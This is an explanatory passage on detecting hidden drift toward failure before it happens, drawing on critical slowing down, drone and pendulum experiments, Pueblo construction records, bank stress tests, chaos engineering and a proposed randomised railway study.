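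The only evidence that institutions stop serving people they no longer need is the disputed comparison with oil. There are no data on whether people could reverse the decline, and it would be inevitable only if they couldn't. People can already practice skills without AI, have humans review important code and release updates gradually, though the first two reduce output somewhat. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare changed their methods after failures that millions of people noticed. A slow loss of skill or influence might never cause such a failure, and then those willing to sacrifice something to correct it would have to persuade everyone else while the figures were still good.

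## Whether the danger can be measured before the failure

To correct a hidden course toward disaster in time, people need a measurement that gets worse while the usual performance figures still look good. They can look for one in the system's everyday fluctuations, or by deliberately stressing the system and seeing how well it holds up.

### Slower recovery near a critical point

A system close to a critical point takes longer to return to normal after a disturbance. Researchers call this *critical slowing down*. In the railway delay model, for example, a delay carries over to many later trains when the buffers are barely large enough.

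The simplest version follows one number, x, the system's distance from its normal state. Each day the system keeps a fraction φ (phi) of yesterday's distance and receives a new random disturbance:

x(t+1) = φ × x(t) + noise

As φ approaches 1, more of each disturbance remains when the next one arrives, so x swings more widely. In the long run its variance V, the usual measure of spread, is the same every day, so V = φ²V + the variance of the noise. Solving for V gives the variance of the noise divided by (1 − φ²).

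| φ | Days for a disturbance to shrink by half | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50.3 |

Each day also resembles the day before more closely. The correlation between consecutive days, called the *lag-1 autocorrelation*, equals φ. An observer can estimate it from a record of x without knowing how the system works. This is partly why Dakos et al., in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, call such warning signs a powerful generic tool.

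Variance is easy to misread because it can rise without any change in φ. If the disturbances double in size while φ stays at 0.5, the variance rises fourfold, to 5.33 times the original noise variance, which is almost the same as if φ alone had risen to 0.9. Autocorrelation distinguishes the two cases because it stays at 0.5 in the first. But autocorrelation can also rise for a harmless reason, such as bad weather starting to come in longer spells.

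The method needs a lot of data. With 20 yearly figures, an estimate of φ is typically wrong by about 0.2, so nobody could tell 0.5 from 0.7. With 2,000 readings the typical error is about 0.02. Machines that log hundreds of readings a second are therefore much easier to test than societies.

### Drones with damaged propellers

A controller can hide damage by working harder to compensate for it. *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem and cites the 2021 crash of a Sriwijaya Air jet, in which faults had built up and the control systems reacted late and too strongly. In their own tests, the researchers cut 10% or 15% off the tip of one propeller on small four-propeller drones. The drones consistently lost control at about 30% damage, and sometimes at 15% during demanding manoeuvres.

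The team analysed 247 flights of about a minute each: 50 without damage, 105 with 10% damage and 92 with 15%. With 10% damage, the drone followed almost the same path as an undamaged one, so its path showed little sign of the damage. The team instead used rotor speed, which reflects how hard the controller is working, and calculated its autocorrelation over windows of 0.6 seconds.

Autocorrelation rose with damage. If someone picked one rotor's typical value from a damaged flight and one from an undamaged flight, the damaged flight would have the higher value 59% of the time at 10% damage and 76% at 15%, compared with 50% by chance. The difference is clear over many flights but is weak evidence about any single one, and wind made moderate damage harder to recognise. The measure also requires a healthy drone for comparison and does not show how close the drone is to the critical point. All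 247 flights ended without a crash, so they link autocorrelation to damage but do not show how well it predicts a crash.

A simulation in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (van Beers, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a pure hidden trajectory. A controller balances a pendulum upright on a moving cart while the force that topples it grows stronger. Doubling that force raised the average error from 0.0024 to 0.0028 radians, still slightly below the error at half the normal force. Autocorrelation rose from 0.74 to 0.79. At 2.5 times the normal force, the pendulum still never fell, but the average error had more than quadrupled. At three times the force, it fell in 98% of runs. The average error also gave a warning before the pendulum fell, but later than the autocorrelation did.

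In *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026) built a threshold-based alarm and tested it on 91 real losses of control. In most of them, the drone spun too fast for its controller to keep up.

| Drone | Losses of control detected | False alarms on ordinary flights |
|---|---|---|
| DataCan75 | 48 of 49 | 1 of 6 |
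| CineGo | 34 of 34 | 2 of 11 |
| SuperKnight5 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| DamselFly | 4 of 4 | 1 of 13 |
| All four | 90 of 91 | 5 of 31 |

The alarm came as much as 0.9 seconds before the loss of control, long enough for a drone's controller to react. The researchers chose the alarm's settings for the first two drones, then reused most of the CineGo settings on the SuperKnight5 and the DamselFly. The latter two are therefore the fairer test of the alarm, though a small one.

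The false alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where losses of control are rare. Suppose one flight in a thousand is heading for a loss of control. In 10,000 flights, the alarm would catch nearly all of the 10 real cases but would also go off on about 1,600 safe flights. A drone can respond by slowing down for a moment, with almost no disruption, but if a hospital closed its operating theatres at every such alarm, its staff would soon start to ignore it.

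### Pueblo villages before they changed

*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* notes that researchers rarely look for these signals in societies. The most detailed attempt is *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021). Archaeologists have recovered large numbers of building timbers in the American Southwest, and the tree rings show the year people felled each tree. Scheffer and colleagues used yearly counts of these trees from about AD 500 to 1300. Construction dwindled five times in that period, and most of those times people also changed where they lived, how they built and what their pottery looked like.

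Scheffer and colleagues reasoned that when people lose faith in their way of life, the unrest after a bad harvest takes longer to fade, so each year's construction resembles the previous year's more closely. This resemblance, measured as autocorrelation, rose in the decades before four of the five transformations. A pattern this strong was rare in 1,000 randomised versions of the data (P = 0.0038). Poor years for maize occurred throughout the record, usually without ending a period, so bad harvests alone do not explain the changes.

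The exception is the last of the five transformations, which had no clear warning. In the late thirteenth century, every remaining farmer left the northern part of the region. *Consequences of climate-driven relocation in the Prehispanic US Southwest* describes a famine, a village whose people left most of their belongings behind, and a battle that killed at least 40 residents of another village. This is the closest of the five cases to a disaster in the strict sense. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that the record for that period may be too short and noisy to show a warning, or that this collapse was of a different kind, since it came with a severe downturn in the climate.

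The other four warnings may also be weaker than they look. The researchers examined phases in which construction was growing. When only a few timbers survive from each year, the count depends largely on chance, which hides any resemblance between the counts of neighbouring years. As the counts grow, the resemblance becomes visible even if the society recovers from bad years as fast as ever. No one can calculate a false-alarm rate either, because every period in the record ended in a transformation.

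### Warnings that appear by chance, and failures without any

Studying only systems that collapsed can produce false warning signs. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated animal populations that return to a stable size after ordinary losses but die out if they fall below a threshold. Conditions never changed, so no population was moving towards a critical point, but 266 collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to have risen before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole.

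This happens because a population can reach the threshold only through many losses in quick succession, and such a run makes each value resemble the one before. The error is a statistical one, similar to hindsight bias. Prosecutors make it when they treat a rare match as proof of guilt, although several innocent people in a city of millions may match the description.

The drone experiments mostly avoid this problem, because the researchers chose how damaged each drone was. The Pueblo study is more exposed to it. Its randomised series are a good check against trends that arise by chance, but unlike the real periods, they did not have to end in a collapse.

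Boettiger and Hastings (2012) complain in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* that researchers hardly ever report how often their warning signs are wrong. They found that error rates can be high even under favourable assumptions. They add that warning signs cannot be expected to predict a collapse caused by a large outside shock or by chance alone, or one in which conditions change too fast to leave a trend.

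An untested weakness is just as hard to detect this way. For example, ordinary disturbances never triggered the flaw in CrowdStrike's software, so the flaw would not have slowed the software's recovery from them.

Banking crises have tended to follow unusual calm, so smaller swings can be the warning sign. A regulator who waited for larger swings would have felt safest while the danger was building.

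### Causing small failures on purpose

A direct test can find a weakness that everyday disturbances never expose. In a bank *stress test*, regulators imagine a severe recession, estimate the bank's losses, and check whether it would have enough of its own money left. In 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest bank groups, found that ten would fall short, and required those ten to raise about $75 billion in total. But the Belgian-French bank Dexia passed a European test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. The test had concentrated on losses, while Dexia's immediate problem was that it could no longer get short-term loans.

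Large banks seldom fail, so it is harder to establish whether stress tests prevent failures. In *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests*, Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018) found that tested banks lent less, especially to risky borrowers. This should make the banks safer, but it is indirect evidence that the tests prevent failures, and some of the borrowers the banks turned away may have been sound.

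Software engineers can test the real system. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to deal with the result. In September 2014 Amazon, which rents servers to Netflix, had to restart many of them at short notice. Of the 218 Netflix database servers affected, 22 did not come back, and Netflix reported no interruption to its service. This is the company's own account, without a comparison group. Shutting down single servers had not prepared Netflix for Christmas Eve 2012, when the Amazon service that distributes traffic among servers failed and Netflix went down for hours.

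In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan and colleagues examined 198 failures in five widely used systems that run on many computers at once. They traced 92% of the catastrophic failures to software that had detected an error and then handled it badly. They judged that simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. They made this judgement with hindsight, but engineers can run such tests before anything fails.

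Random shutdowns also protect the safety margin. If a manager removes the spare servers, customers will notice within days, so the spare capacity no longer looks like waste.

Drills without automation apply the same idea to people. Bainbridge recommended them for keeping up skills, but they also measure how well staff cope, even if nobody improves.

The evidence that drills reduce harm is mixed. After a hospital in Bristol began regular training for childbirth emergencies, brain injuries from lack of oxygen fell from 27 to 14 per 10,000 births. A later randomised trial of the same kind of training in twelve Scottish maternity units found no improvement in babies' condition at birth. Tests can also cause the failure they are meant to prevent, as when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a safety test in 1986.

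### Five measures of fragility

These methods measure different things. *A Framework for Fragility* (Margalef, Mayoral and colleagues, 2025) defines fragility as how easily something fails, and requires researchers to define the failure before measuring anything. It distinguishes five measures. The table applies them to a hospital that loses its computers and counts as failing if it has to turn emergency patients away.

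| Measure | What it would be for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Critical stress | The number of hours without computers before it turns patients away |
| Damage condition | Whether it turns patients away during a 12-hour outage |
| Conditional probability | The chance that it does so if a 12-hour outage happens |
| Unconditional probability | The chance that it does so in a given year, whether or not there is an outage |
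| Composite index | A score that combines, for example, staffing, training and backup systems |

A bank stress test checks a damage condition, and a drill that continues until staff can no longer cope measures the critical stress. The hazard rate is an unconditional probability. Autocorrelation doesn't count as any of the five until researchers have compared it with actual failures, though it could form part of an index. Margalef and colleagues warn that an index is easy to build but hard to interpret, because nobody knows what a difference of two points means in practice.

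The measures can rank the same risks differently. In an example from the paper, a building in Japan has a 30% chance of collapsing if an earthquake strikes, and one in Spain has a 60% chance. But the chance of an earthquake is 20% in Japan and 5% in Spain, so the more fragile Spanish building has the lower overall chance of collapse, 3% compared with 6%.

An optimisation can produce the same disagreement within one institution. Suppose a hospital has a 10% chance of a long computer outage each year and a 10% chance of failing if one happens, so its yearly risk of failure is 1%. A better system cuts the chance of an outage to 2%, but the staff lose practice with paper records, and their chance of failing in an outage rises to 40%. The yearly risk falls to 0.8%, and the hospital's record improves. Before an outage, only a drill could reveal that the staff have become worse at handling one.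 If a wave of cyberattacks then raises the chance of an outage back to 10%, the yearly risk rises to 4%.

### A study of one railway

A railway would be a good place to test the survivors' question, because small disturbances happen there every day. Suppose a railway with 24 lines wants to shorten stops by cutting spare time at stations from five minutes to three. It measures all the lines for a year. Then, at the start of each of the next three years, it makes the cut on another six lines chosen at random. The remaining six lines keep the five minutes and get more reliable doors and signals for the same money.

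Lines still waiting for the cut are the comparison group, so the railway can compare how tighter and looser timetables perform in the same storm on the same day. The lines should share few trains and crews, or delays will spread from one group to another. The railway also has to define failure in advance, for example as a day when a line cancels more than a third of its trains. It would record the following before and after each change.

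| Condition for inevitability | What to record |
|---|---|
| The gain was real | Passengers, costs and punctuality, including the cost of later disruption |
| It required this kind of change | The same figures on the lines with better doors and signals |
| The change raised the danger | Failure days, the time each line takes to recover from a delay, the autocorrelation of delays, and how often dispatchers have to intervene |
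| No available correction would have worked | Every proposal to restore spare time, with its cost, who decided on it and what happened |

Twice a year, the railway would also take a train out of service without warning at a quiet hour and have dispatchers run each line in a simulator without their software.

Over four years, the 18 lines that get the cut provide 36 line-years before it and 36 after it. If each line normally has one failure day a year and the cut doubles that, the railway should see about 36 failure days before the cut and 72 after, a difference that chance would rarely produce. If each line normally fails once in twenty years, the railway should see about two failures before and four after, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. For rare failures, the study would have to rely on recovery times and drills.

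In the fifth year, the railway randomly gives some lines tighter budgets than others, and managers set the spare time on their own lines within those budgets. A randomly chosen half of the managers see the recovery times every month, while the rest see only costs and punctuality. An independent safety officer sees all of these figures and restores the spare minutes wherever recovery takes longer than an agreed limit.

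| Claim | Results in favour | Results against |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Lines with shorter stops carry more passengers, but recover more slowly and fail more often | Recovery and failures stay the same, which would count against the claim for this railway only |
| Tendency | Managers with tighter budgets cut further, even as recovery slows | Managers stop cutting or restore spare time, whatever their budget |
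| Inevitability | No line achieves the gain without the cut, and every attempt to restore spare time fails or comes too late | One line achieves the gain with better doors and signals, or restores its spare time soon enough |

Results supporting the possibility claim would concern bad days, not disasters, because no railway would let the experiment go that far. Results supporting the inevitability claim would also need an explanation of why other railways could do no better. The safety officer's corrections would be evidence that restoring spare time works, but the officer can make them only because the study grants that power. What managers do in the fifth year would be better evidence of whether an ordinary railway would correct itself, especially if those who can see recovery slowing act sooner than those who cannot.
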